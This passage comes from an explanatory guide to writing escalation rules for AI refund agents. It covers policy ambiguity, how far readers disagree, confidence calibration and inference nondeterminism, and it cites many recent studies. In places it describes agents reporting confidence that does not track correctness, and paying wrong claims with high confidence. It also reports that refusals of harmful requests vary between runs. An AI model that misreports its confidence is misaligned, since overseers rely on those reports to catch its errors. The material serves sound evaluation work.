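In 2026 the company Sierra released a revised benchmark, τ³-bench, in which it changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven that Cao had identified. Sierra changed the customers' instructions and the answer keys but not the policy text.

Two of the revised tasks involve basic economy, the cheapest fare. The policy forbids changes to basic economy flights but lets any customer "change cabin without changing the flights". A customer could therefore upgrade first and then change flights, because the ticket is no longer basic economy. Sierra settled one task by having the customer ask to do this, and the new answer key allows it. In the other, the customer refuses any upgrade, and the correct action in the answer key is to turn down the flight change.

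Cao describes these as opposite answers under the same clause, but they don't strictly contradict each other, because the two customers want different things. Cao's proposed amendment would produce both answers, since the agent may not suggest an upgrade as a way around the restriction but may carry one out if the customer asks.

The main problem is that nobody could have worked out this rule from the policy. If another customer asks whether there is any way to change her cheap ticket, the amendment specifies whether the agent should mention the upgrade, while neither corrected task does. The amendment would also save the next task writer from guessing what Sierra meant.

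The shop's owner has the same choice when a colleague complains that the agent refunded the grinder and the kettle without asking. She can record that one case as a missed escalation, or settle every later case like it by changing the trigger to "if total refunds on an order exceed $200".

### Measuring how far readers differ

Cao's audit depended largely on one person's judgement of what a clause could mean. Another approach is to have several readers apply a rule and measure how far they disagree. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, used five language models as the readers. They measured disagreement by entropy:

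H = −Σ p log₂ p

p is the share of readers who give a particular verdict, and the sum covers all the verdicts. H is 0 if five readers agree, 0.72 if they split four to one, and 0.97 if they split three to two.

The five models applied 56 rules, adapted from the principles Anthropic published for its model Claude, to 1,000 real chatbot conversations. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. Many of the rules rely on words like "ethical", so some of this disagreement is over conditions that inherently require judgment.

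Courts limit such disagreement partly by using recognised methods of interpretation, such as keeping to the literal text or reading it in light of its purpose. He et al. wrote 12 such methods into instructions for the models and tested them on the five rules with the highest entropy. On each rule, the models disagreed most, or nearly so, when they were given no method. Many of the methods reduced disagreement over a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for a rule about "humanity's benefit".

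The shop could use its own method, such as "if a limit has two readings, follow the one that requires escalation". This would reduce missed escalations but cause some needless ones. It would work only when the agent noticed both readings.

The researchers also had a model rewrite five rules. This time a single model served as all the readers, applying each of the 12 methods in turn. On 5,000 conversations not used in the rewriting, average entropy fell from between 0.27 and 0.41 to between 0.02 and 0.10.

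Some of that improvement may have come from changing what the rules require. One rule originally required the model to "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty, but the new version only forbids promoting or condoning them, so the model no longer has a duty to oppose them. Readers could disagree about whether a reply with a bread recipe satisfies the original rule, but it clearly satisfies the new one. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning, though He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent verdicts don't guarantee that a rule still matches its author's intent. For example, a rule to escalate every refund would also have an entropy of zero, even if its author wanted only some refunds escalated.

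Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, separate disagreement between readers from indecision within each reader. They ask every reader two questions about a case: whether the policy permits it and whether the policy prohibits it. A reader scores 1 for "permits", 0 for "prohibits" and 0.5 if she answers no to both. If m is the average score, the ambiguity of the case is

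d = 4m(1 − m)

and the ambiguity of the policy is the average of d over all cases.

Suppose four people consider whether Rule A lets the agent pay for the grinder and the kettle without a person. If two are sure that it does and two are sure that it doesn't, m is 0.5 and d is 1. The values are the same if none of them can tell. The owner can distinguish these cases because d is the sum of two parts. One is the average of 4x(1 − x) over the readers' scores x, which measures indecision, and the other is four times the variance of those scores, which measures disagreement. If her readers are sure but disagree, she has to choose between their readings, and if nobody can tell, she probably has to add something to the rule.

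Models can stand in for the readers, but only roughly. Dong and colleagues had 30 people apply each of 20 university speech policies to 20 real controversies. Simulated readers ranked the policies by ambiguity in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.48. Asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy was worked much worse. On another set of policies, some of which the researchers designed to sound decisive but divide readers, the direct ratings nearly reversed the intended order. This is a good reason to give a model cases instead of asking whether a rule is clear, though it doesn't show how often direct ratings fail in ordinary use. The scores are also only relative, so a score of 0.3 means little unless another version of the rule has been tested with the same cases and readers.

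There is some evidence that unclear text leads to real disputes. Hall and Paschal had a model score the clarity of contracts on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. According to Dong and colleagues, when a contract that later ended in a dispute was compared with one that didn't, the disputed one had the lower clarity score about 75% of the time. Hall and Paschal had to design their scoring guide for these contracts, so a shop would need its own.

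### A real returns policy

*DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on ambiguities in Amazon's actual returns policy. The policy requires returned items to have their tags attached. Anyone can see whether a tag is attached, but the policy doesn't make clear whether a missing tag rules out the return or only reduces the refund.

The researchers wrote 40 return requests whose outcomes depended on such ambiguities and gave each to 10 simulated customers with different personalities. Four models handled the resulting 400 scenarios and could reach seven outcomes, including a full refund, a denial and escalation. All four reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of scenarios, and each reached a different outcome in 13.3%.

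The 4.2% figure makes the models look more different from one another than they are, since four models have more chances to disagree than two. In a smaller sample, two runs of the same model agreed 44.7% of the time on average, and two models from different labs agreed 26.7%. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent with itself, at 69.5%, and gpt-oss-120b the least, at 28.6%. Some of this variation came from the simulated customers, who didn't say the same things each time. Two people who judged which outcomes were plausible for 10 of the requests also disagreed substantially, so the models weren't simply misreading a clear policy.

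Borkakoty and colleagues then compared two remedies on 80 scenarios. Clarifying the policy raised the average score on every dimension they measured, including policy adherence and conversation quality. A block of fixed rules that dictated how to resolve each ambiguity scored lower than the clarified policy on all of them. This is limited evidence against explicit rules, because a model scored the conversations, and the scores don't show how often the agents agreed or whether a shop would have preferred the outcomes.

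### Testing the text before any agent runs

The shop's owner can find many of these gaps with a list of cases, a few readers and perhaps an afternoon.

1. Check the wording. *SafePyramid* (2026), a test of how well models apply written policies, has a useful checklist. Besides ruling out vague words, it requires each exception to name the rule it overrides. For a long policy, software can also look for conflicts. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) describes a system that turns clauses into logical constraints and uses a solver to find any that both require and forbid the same thing.

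2. Generate boundary cases. *Sketch-based Access Control* (2026) does this for privacy rules. A model breaks each rule into the factors it depends on and marks cases just inside, just outside and clearly outside its boundary, along with ambiguous ones. A fixed algorithm selects which cases to test, and the model writes them up as short stories. For Rule A, the factors would include the amount, the number of items and orders, the timing and the form of payment. The list should include refunds of $199, $200 and $201, the grinder and the kettle, the replacement coffee machine, and a customer who passes the identity check on her third attempt.

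3. Write down the owner's intended answers before any reader responds, since the readers may all agree on the wrong one.

4. Have several readers apply the rule separately. For each case they answer "escalate", "don't escalate" or "can't tell", and note which words they relied on. The staff who will handle the escalations are good readers, and models from different companies can supplement them.

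5. Rewrite the rule where the readers disagree with each other or with the owner. A conflict needs an order of priority, and an undefined precondition needs a definition. Then give the new text to fresh readers, with some new cases. The old cases that caused no trouble should go back in too, since a change in their answers would show that the rewrite had altered more than it was meant to.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues did something similar on a much larger scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025). They wrote more than 300,000 requests that each forced a choice between two values, and gave the requests to 12 models. They checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification for model behaviour. By majority vote, three judge models found a problem with all five answers in 9.7% of the cases where the five models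 disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. The judges agreed in only about 70% of pairwise comparisons, and much of their disagreement came from reading the specification differently. Disagreement is therefore a reason to look at the text again, although it doesn't show which reading is right.

No list of cases will cover every request. *DoubleAgents* (2025) describes a system that coordinates tasks such as inviting speakers. Its agent asks the user whenever no existing policy covers a request, for example when a speaker wants to appear by video, and then uses the answer to refine the policy. A language model decides whether a policy covers the request, so it may overlook a gap, but each answer can settle similar requests later.

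After a round of testing, the owner might replace Rule A's first two triggers with these:

- Escalate before any refund, store credit or replacement that would bring the total for the customer's original order above $200, even if the agent has since split the order.
- Escalate if the identity check has failed twice in the same conversation. A time-out counts as a failure, and a later success doesn't cancel the earlier ones.

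She would add that both triggers override the instruction to immediately refund lost parcels. The agent can still refund two $150 grinders from separate orders on the same day without asking anyone, but she has now chosen to allow this.

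## What "seeming unsure" can mean

The owner could fix Rule A by deciding which total counts as one refund. Rule B, "escalate if you seem unsure", is more ambiguous, because "unsure" could mean at least five things. Suppose the agent looks at the cracked coffee machine and writes, "The photo is a little dark, but this is probably a crack." When asked how confident it is that the customer qualifies for a refund, it answers 85%. The owner might base the rule on the word "probably", on the 85%, or on something that appears in neither.

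| Reading of "unsure" | How to measure it | Who can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging words | Look for phrases such as "probably" in the agent's text | Anyone who can read the text |
| Stated confidence | Ask the agent for a number or a rating | Anyone who can send it a prompt |
| Token probabilities | Record how likely the model made each word, or piece of a word, that it wrote | Whoever runs the model, and customers if the provider shares the figures |
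| Disagreement among repeated answers | Run the same claim several times and compare the decisions | Anyone willing to pay for the extra runs |
| Internal state | Train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity | Someone with the model's weights and labelled examples |

Two people who read the same hedge often disagree about how much doubt it expresses. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked native speakers of seven languages what range of confidence each of 80 phrases in their language expressed. Some people's ranges for the same phrase didn't overlap. Having another model judge the hedge doesn't remove the problem, because models read the same phrase as more confident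 when they treat the statement it is attached to as true, according to earlier work described in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026).

A lookup table that scores how confident each phrase sounds would at least make the reading repeatable. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) compiles average human readings, with "not sure" at 0.42 and "I'm not sure, but it may be" at 0.53. A program that escalated anything below 0.5 would always escalate the first phrase and never the second, though few customers would notice a difference between them.

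The agent's choice of phrase may also carry little information about its confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether 13 models used hedges consistently by their own standards. They estimated the confidence behind each hedged sentence by checking how often the model's repeated answers contradicted it. For GPT-5, the average confidence behind a phrase on one set of questions predicted the confidence behind it in new cases from the same set with an error of 0.11, but the error rose to 0.26 on other sets. Different phrases also tended to reflect similar levels of confidence.

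Two people who look at the same run see the same token probabilities, but they may disagree about which ones matter. On a multiple-choice question, they can compare the probabilities of the answer letters. A refund agent instead writes a paragraph and then a tool request, and a low probability for "cracked" may only mean that "broken" would have worked as well. Terranova and colleagues also note that providers of leading commercial models often withhold these probabilities.

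Repeated answers are easier to interpret. If four of five drafts pay the claim and one refuses it, agreement is 80%, although five new drafts might give 60% or 100%. The bigger problem is that a model can repeat the same mistake. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, had two models answer 99 trivia questions, then answer each one three more times. DeepSeek Flash repeated four of its nine wrong answers all three times, and Claude Sonnet 5 repeated two of its eight.

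A probe's reading depends on what it was trained to predict and which layer of the model it reads, so two teams could easily build probes that disagree. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether a model's repeated answers to a question would differ. The probes worked from very early layers on factual questions. But in 9 of 11 tests, a program that saw only the words of the question did at least as well as the probe at those early layers, so the probe may have been detecting the kind of question rather than the model's state.

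Ghosh and colleagues also compared three of the readings on the same questions, using five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Stated confidence was almost unrelated to agreement among repeated answers and to the probe's output, with a correlation of 0.086. For small models like these, two owners who chose different readings of Rule B could escalate largely different claims.

### A number the agent supplies itself

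Stated confidence is the easiest reading of "seeming unsure" to turn into a trigger, such as "escalate if stated confidence is below 0.7". This rule is as explicit in form as "escalate if the refund exceeds $200", because code only has to compare two numbers.

But the agent writes one of the numbers, so that number isn't an attested field. Copying it to a log that the agent can't alter proves that the agent stated 85%, but not that the claim had an 85% chance of being valid. The refund amount isn't attested either, but a wrong amount shows up in the payment, while nothing outside the agent depends on its confidence being accurate.

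The owner could instead have her own code count disagreements among repeated drafts. But the agent would still write every draft, and nobody could work out the count from the claim alone.

If she does use stated confidence, she has to specify what the agent is supposed to be confident about. The agent may be sure that the machine is cracked but unsure whether the policy covers it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related finding that an agent can be overconfident that it should call a tool and underconfident in its final answer, or the reverse.

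The wording of the question matters too. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and reworded the request for confidence, for example to ask how likely the answer was to be wrong. The rewording moved the stated confidence across a threshold of 0.8 for between 4% and 9% of answers. Ghosh and colleagues varied the format more, asking for a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels, or a choice between answering and passing when a wrong answer would lose points. The correlations between the three formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. The models gave a number of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 responses, yet they chose to pass on 27% of those same questions.

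It also matters whether code or the agent compares the agent's confidence with the threshold. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, told models to answer a question only if their confidence exceeded a given threshold. They estimated that when GPT-4o's token probabilities implied 80% confidence, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only about 46%. GPT-4o's own rating of its confidence may have differed from its token probabilities, but an owner relying on the instruction would still find it hard to predict whether it would answer. The same wording had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which rarely abstained until the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and picked the most effective one.

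Code would apply the 0.7 threshold exactly. It should probably record the agent's confidence before the agent receives the threshold, since Kumaran and colleagues found that token-based confidence measured after the instruction already reflected that instruction.

### Calibration and discrimination

An agent's stated confidence can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is right on 80% of the claims where it states 80%. It discriminates well if it gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

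To measure calibration error, sort the claims into groups by stated confidence. If group b contains n_b of the N claims, with average confidence c_b and a share a_b decided correctly, then

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |a_b − c_b|

AUROC, a common measure of discrimination, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

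Suppose three agents each handle 100 claims and each decide 80 correctly.

| Agent | Stated confidence | Calibration error | Discrimination | Wrong decisions caught below 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on every claim | 0 | 0.5 | 0 of 20 |
| B | 99% on the 80 right decisions, 95% on the 20 wrong ones | 0.20 | 1 | 0 of 20 |
| C | 90% on 80 claims (72 right), 40% on 20 claims (8 right) | 0 | 0.75 | 12 of 20 |

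Agent A is perfectly calibrated but useless for escalation, and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also points out that this can happen. Agent B is badly overconfident, but a threshold of 97% would catch every wrong decision with no needless escalations. Agent C catches 12 wrong decisions but makes 8 needless escalations. An owner can correct for poor calibration by moving the threshold, but no threshold can help if the agent reports the same confidence for right and wrong decisions.

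Real models show both patterns. On 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues found that models' stated confidence had about half the calibration error of agreement among repeated answers (0.037 against 0.070). But stated confidence was only about half as good at separating right answers from wrong ones, because most of its values were close to the models' average accuracy. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes a forecasting model closer to Agent B. Its forecasts at 93% were right only 70% of the time, but its discrimination was a useful 0.76.

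Discrimination can also depend on when a model rates its confidence. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's discrimination score in mathematics was 0.50 when it rated its confidence before solving a problem and 0.79 when it did so afterwards. A shop should therefore ask for the agent's confidence after the agent has drafted a decision but before it pays.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, May 2026, since revised) shows how badly calibration can fail in small models. The audit covered 15 open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and concentrated on five of them. The researchers gave each model 500 examples from each of five benchmarks, using five versions of the prompt, including a plain paraphrase, one that moved the instruction and one that added worked examples. The largest errors came on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions with up to ten options.

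| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Stated confidence above accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2 billion | 23% | 60 points |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 29% | 61 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.0 billion | 16% | 78 points |
| Mistral 7B | 7.2 billion | 28% | 71 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6 billion | 26% | 67 points |

All five models stayed overconfident when asked for a percentage instead of a decimal. On the easier benchmarks, stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than token probabilities and sometimes worse, so someone who tested only easy cases might have missed the problem.

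When Mistral 7B classified film reviews, a program could read a stated confidence from at least 94% of its replies under three versions of the prompt, but from only 0.2% under the paraphrase. A rule based on stated confidence therefore has to specify what happens when the program can't read one, and escalation is the safer choice.

These models are far smaller than the leading ones, so the size of their errors is weak evidence about the agent a shop would buy today. The missing numbers are still a useful warning, because the owner may not notice them if her code continues whenever a number is blank.

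### Confidence and the choice to commit

A low confidence rating might mean that a model's answer is likely to be wrong, or that the model is likely to withhold it. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, June 2026) measured how well stated confidence predicted each. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence, without being told it could later abstain. It then saw its answer again and chose either to commit, which would supposedly show the answer to a user, or to abstain and reply "I don't know".

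Kumaran tested Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B without extended reasoning, and Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Thinking, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen 3 235B with it. Kumaran gave each model's confidence ratings two discrimination scores, one for how well they predicted the later choice and one for how well they predicted correctness. The score for the choice was higher by an average of 0.16 across 46 combinations of model, benchmark and prompt. Token probabilities showed no reliable gap between the two scores.

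A gap like this could arise simply because a model abstains whenever its confidence falls below some level. Its confidence would then predict abstention very well even if it were only a rough estimate of correctness. Kumaran tested this in the models without extended reasoning by removing the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. If this were the full explanation, the remainder should be noise, but it still predicted abstention, with a median score of 0.64. Its median score for correctness was 0.49, about chance.

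This test assumes that token probabilities capture most of the evidence for an answer. That seems reasonable for those four models, whose token probabilities discriminated better than their stated confidence. The assumption is weaker for the reasoning models, where stated confidence did better in four of the seven available comparisons.

Kumaran found a similar pattern inside Gemma 4. A probe read the model's internal state just after the model answered, before it had seen the prompt that offered the choice. The probe predicted the later choice with a score of 0.94 and correctness with a score of 0.66.

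This makes a confidence trigger partly circular for the shop. A low number mainly indicates that the agent is inclined to hold back, so the trigger comes close to "escalate when you are inclined to escalate". The owner might see in her logs that low confidence and caution go together and conclude that the trigger is working, even if the agent is paying bad claims while reporting high confidence.

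The March study by Kumaran and colleagues shows that confidence affects what a model does, which seems at first to favour Rule B. They measured how Gemma 3 27B's internal activity differed between questions where it strongly preferred answering to abstaining and questions where that preference was weak. They then added this difference to the model's activity on new questions, or subtracted it. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence.

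The researchers defined confidence partly by the model's reluctance to abstain, so some of what they changed may have been that reluctance. The experiment still shows that changing this internal state changes the model's behaviour, which a correlation alone couldn't establish. In the same study, stated confidence helped predict abstention in all four models tested, although it was worse than token probabilities at identifying correct answers.

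The two studies are compatible because a signal can control a decision without being accurate. Suppose a clerk goes to her manager whenever a claim makes her uneasy. Her unease causes every referral, so anything that calms her will reduce their number, but the claims that make her uneasy may not be the bad ones. There is a hint of this in the March experiment, where Gemma's accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 53.7% to 59.2% when its abstention rate rose from 7.0% to 66.5%.

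### Validating a signal on labelled cases

The strongest argument for uncertainty signals is that they can work well, and that an owner can measure how well before relying on them. Meyer and colleagues found discrimination scores of 0.96 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.94 for Claude Sonnet 5 when the models stated their confidence along with their answers. Agreement with three further answers scored only 0.77 and 0.79. Ghosh and colleagues had found that agreement did better than stated confidence, but they used much smaller models, harder questions and ten repeated answers. Neither result settles which signal a shop should use, and the scores from Meyer and colleagues rest on only 17 wrong answers in total.

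Calibration has also improved as models have become more capable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated. Discrimination generally improved on the 26 cleaned-up airline tasks, which resemble the shop's work, but not on GAIA, a test of web research and other open-ended tasks.

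ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared 15 models with a human volunteer on 200 multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, and the volunteer scored 0.105. That slightly flatters Gemini, because the Brier score also rewards accuracy and Gemini answered 83% of the questions correctly, compared with the volunteer's 71%. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, which someone could expect by guessing at random and always stating 25%.

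Instead of relying on such averages, the shop's owner can take 1,000 old claims that staff have carefully decided, run the agent on them without letting it pay, and record its confidence in each decision. Suppose it decides 50 claims wrongly and states less than 70% confidence on 35 of them. A trigger at 0.7 would have caught those 35, or 70% of the wrong decisions. She can also count the right decisions it would have escalated needlessly. With only 50 errors, the true share caught could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 81%.

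This figure, like the detection rate of Claude Code's classifier, doesn't predict what will happen to a particular claim. It also depends on the staff's decisions being right. When Meyer and colleagues checked the answers marked wrong by hand, they found that several were correct and the answer key was mistaken, which had made the models look more overconfident than they were.

The result applies to the model, instructions, confidence question and kinds of claim that she tested, and it may no longer hold if any of them changes. A provider's update may change both the agent's decisions and its confidence, and newer models aren't always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst Brier score in ConfidenceBench, at 0.367, behind Google's older 2.5 models. Rewriting the prompt can also move cases across the threshold, even if the model stays the same.

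New kinds of claim are harder to notice, because nobody at the shop has changed anything. The forecasting model's discrimination was 0.76 overall but only 0.59 on questions drawn from Al Jazeera. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which six leading models had to infer a writer's age. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher on wrong answers. Sending those five models' low-confidence answers to a person would have caught no more errors than choosing answers at random, or would have caught fewer.

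The owner should therefore keep the labelled claims and run them again before she accepts a new model or changes the prompt. She should also add recent claims, including some that the agent paid with high confidence. If staff check only the claims that the agent escalates, she will never find out how many bad claims it paid with high confidence.

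## Different behaviour on identical inputs

When the shop's owner runs her labelled claims a second time, the agent may decide some of them differently, although she has changed neither the claims nor the agent. Suppose she submits the $240 coffee machine claim 20 times under Rule B, and the agent escalates it 18 times and pays it twice. There is a simple argument that nobody can verify a rule like this. It has two premises:

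1. Verifying a rule means showing that it requires a definite action on a given input.
2. If the same input sometimes leads to escalation and sometimes doesn't, one observed run doesn't settle what the next run will do.

The conclusion is that nobody can verify a condition that yields different behaviour on identical inputs.

The first premise describes testability, which lets the owner write an answer key before the agent runs. The premise uses "verify" in a strict sense, since people can also verify how often something happens, but it seems right for a single claim. The second premise is hard to dispute. The problem is the step to the conclusion, because the first premise is about what the rule requires and the second is about what the agent does.

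Rule A would require escalation in all 20 runs, so the two payments would be breaches. Under Rule B, the requirement depends on the agent's state, so the requirement may have changed along with the behaviour. Perhaps the agent seemed unsure in 18 runs and sure in two, and obeyed the rule in all 20. The argument therefore works against Rule B but not against Rule A, even if the agent escalates in the same 18 runs under both.

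Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) make a similar distinction for software development in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*. They let a model's work vary from run to run but fix the check for accepting the result in advance. They also ignore any difference that doesn't affect a later step. By that standard, two runs in which the agent escalates are equivalent for the shop, even if the agent explains itself differently to the customer.

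Moving Rule A into code would stop both payments, but the same complaint could still lead to different outcomes, because the code checks the agent's refund request and the agent may write a different request each time. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran agents repeatedly on identical tasks. The agents mostly picked the same tools in the same order (average consistency score 0.87) but were less consistent in the values they gave those tools (0.69). If the agent requests the full $240 in one run and a partial refund of $190 in another, the code pauses the first and pays the second, and it applies the rule correctly both times.

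### Where the variation comes from

Some of the variation is deliberate. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. The software around it then picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most probable one. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable token, which ought to make the output repeatable.

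In practice, a model often gives different replies to the same request, even at temperature zero. Researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent the open model Qwen3-235B the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting, generating 1,000 tokens each time (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). They got 80 distinct replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 gave it as "New York City".

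The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a standard program calculates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because the 0.1 is rounded away when added to such a large number, but it calculates 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

The order depends on how busy the server is. To save time, a server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and how it divides up the sums depends on the batch's size. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CORUN*, give the example of adding four numbers. In a batch of one, two processors might each add a pair and then combine the results, while in a larger batch a single processor might add all four in sequence. The totals can differ in their last digits. This is usually harmless, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one is more probable,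 and the model then continues a different text. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, compared replies written on a busy server with replies to the same requests processed one at a time. The two versions often matched for hundreds of tokens, but most diverged almost completely after the first difference.

Thinking Machines points out that a server given exactly the same set of requests would return exactly the same outputs. The inputs therefore weren't really identical, because they included other users' requests, which a user can neither see nor control.

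Other parts of the input can be hidden from a tester too. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) lists web pages that change between runs, session state, and websites' deliberate A/B tests and personalisation. The shop's own records can also change between runs. Suppose a tester twice asks for $150 back on the same order. The agent may pay the first time and escalate the second, because a second payment would bring total refunds on the order to $300. It has followed the owner's revised trigger both times, since the order record changed even though the messages were identical. A fair test requires resetting the records before each run.

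A provider can also change the model. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a support agent that routes 93% of tickets correctly on Monday and 71% on Wednesday because the provider updated the model without telling anyone. The figures are only an illustration, but providers do substitute models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash during question writing. Before the model could be tested on the finished set, it had been retired and requests for it went to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Google may well have announced this, but a shop that missed the notice would only have seen its agent behave differently.

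Even closely related models can differ widely in when they escalate. *Act or Escalate?* estimated the accuracy at which each of eight models would escalate half the time. The figure was 91% for GPT-5-nano and 53% for GPT-5-mini. On decisions that a model gets right 75% of the time, GPT-5-nano would mostly escalate and GPT-5-mini would mostly act. These are two sizes of the same model, not successive versions, so the comparison doesn't show how much a routine update would change escalation.

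Unclear instructions add variation of their own, since the agent may settle on a different reading each time.

### Deterministic modes and their limits

Thinking Machines solved the arithmetic part of the problem by rewriting the relevant operations so that the server adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 replies about Feynman were then identical. In a test with a smaller model, the fix increased the time to serve 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 after some optimisation.

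Two widely used programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, now have modes based on this idea. Gond and colleagues measured how much SGLang's mode could slow a server. With 10 ordinary requests, the server produced 845 tokens per second, and an eleventh ordinary request raised that to 931. If the eleventh request needed a repeatable answer, all 11 had to use the slower arithmetic, and the total fell to 415. Their alternative generates text at full speed and then rechecks only the requests that need to be repeatable. This would suit a company that wants repeatable refund decisions but doesn't mind some variety in its chat replies. Zhao and colleagues instead keep the batch at a fixed size while the model writes, filling empty places with padding. Their throughput was 15% to 324% higher than with the usual deterministic method.

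Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, reported in September that both production modes can still produce mismatches, despite their names. They call a system deterministic if, for a fixed model and set-up, the same prompt and random seed always produce exactly the same scores for each possible next token. They varied things that shouldn't affect those scores, including the batch size, whether the server read the prompt in pieces, and whether it reused stored work from an earlier request. They made 784 comparisons for each configuration on each of two small models.

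| Configuration | Exact matches, Llama 3.1 8B | Exact matches, Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 282 | 78 |
| vLLM, deterministic, FlashAttention 3 | 784 | 209 |
| vLLM, deterministic, Triton | 784 | 447 |
| SGLang, default | 269 | 130 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FlashAttention 3 | 784 | 291 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 402 | 338 |
| Qin and colleagues' own engine | 784 | 784 |

FlashAttention 3 and Triton are alternative implementations of one part of the calculation. Three of the four deterministic configurations were perfect on Llama, but none was perfect on Gemma, so a configuration that works with one model may not work with another.

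A mismatch here doesn't show that a decision would change. Qin and colleagues compared scores rather than words, and a difference in the last digit of a score seldom changes the word. They say a mismatch isn't necessarily a bug. Their own engine, which comes with a computer-checked proof, matched every time on all seven models they tried. They also point out that being deterministic doesn't make an engine correct, since one that always returned zeros would be deterministic too.

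All these guarantees depend on a fixed set-up. Zhao and colleagues, for example, don't promise the same output after a change of hardware, software version or number format. A shop that rents its model also depends on what the provider offers. According to *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), some leading models may not accept a temperature setting. The same paper found that a model replayed exactly when it ran locally, handled one request at a time and used a fixed random seed. A bank could perhaps arrange this for a few important decisions, but it would be expensive for a busy refund desk.

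### How often the decision changes

Eighty different texts about Feynman could all lead to the same decision, and the shop's owner mainly cares about decisions. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) reports on agents that sorted each of 50 compliance cases several times. A Qwen model made the same decision every time on all 50 cases, GPT-OSS on 43 and Claude Sonnet on 41. In three cases, GPT-OSS changed its decision even though it used the same sequence of tools every time, so comparing only the tool logs would have missed those changes.

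*The Instability of Safety* (2025) examined another stop-or-go decision, whether a model refuses a harmful request. The average flip rate between runs was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

Temperature zero therefore seems to help with refusals, but it doesn't help everywhere and can do harm. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 programming tasks. With a simple set of tools, one model, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% of the tasks at its usual temperature but only 20.4% at zero. Its total score varied about as much between repetitions at both temperatures. Another model, Devstral-2, did equally well at both.

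Rabanser and colleagues, whose confidence results came up earlier, also measured consistency. They ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks, GAIA and the cleaned-up airline test, using temperature zero wherever the model allowed it. If an agent succeeds on a task in a share p of its runs, its consistency on that task is

consistency = (2p − 1)²

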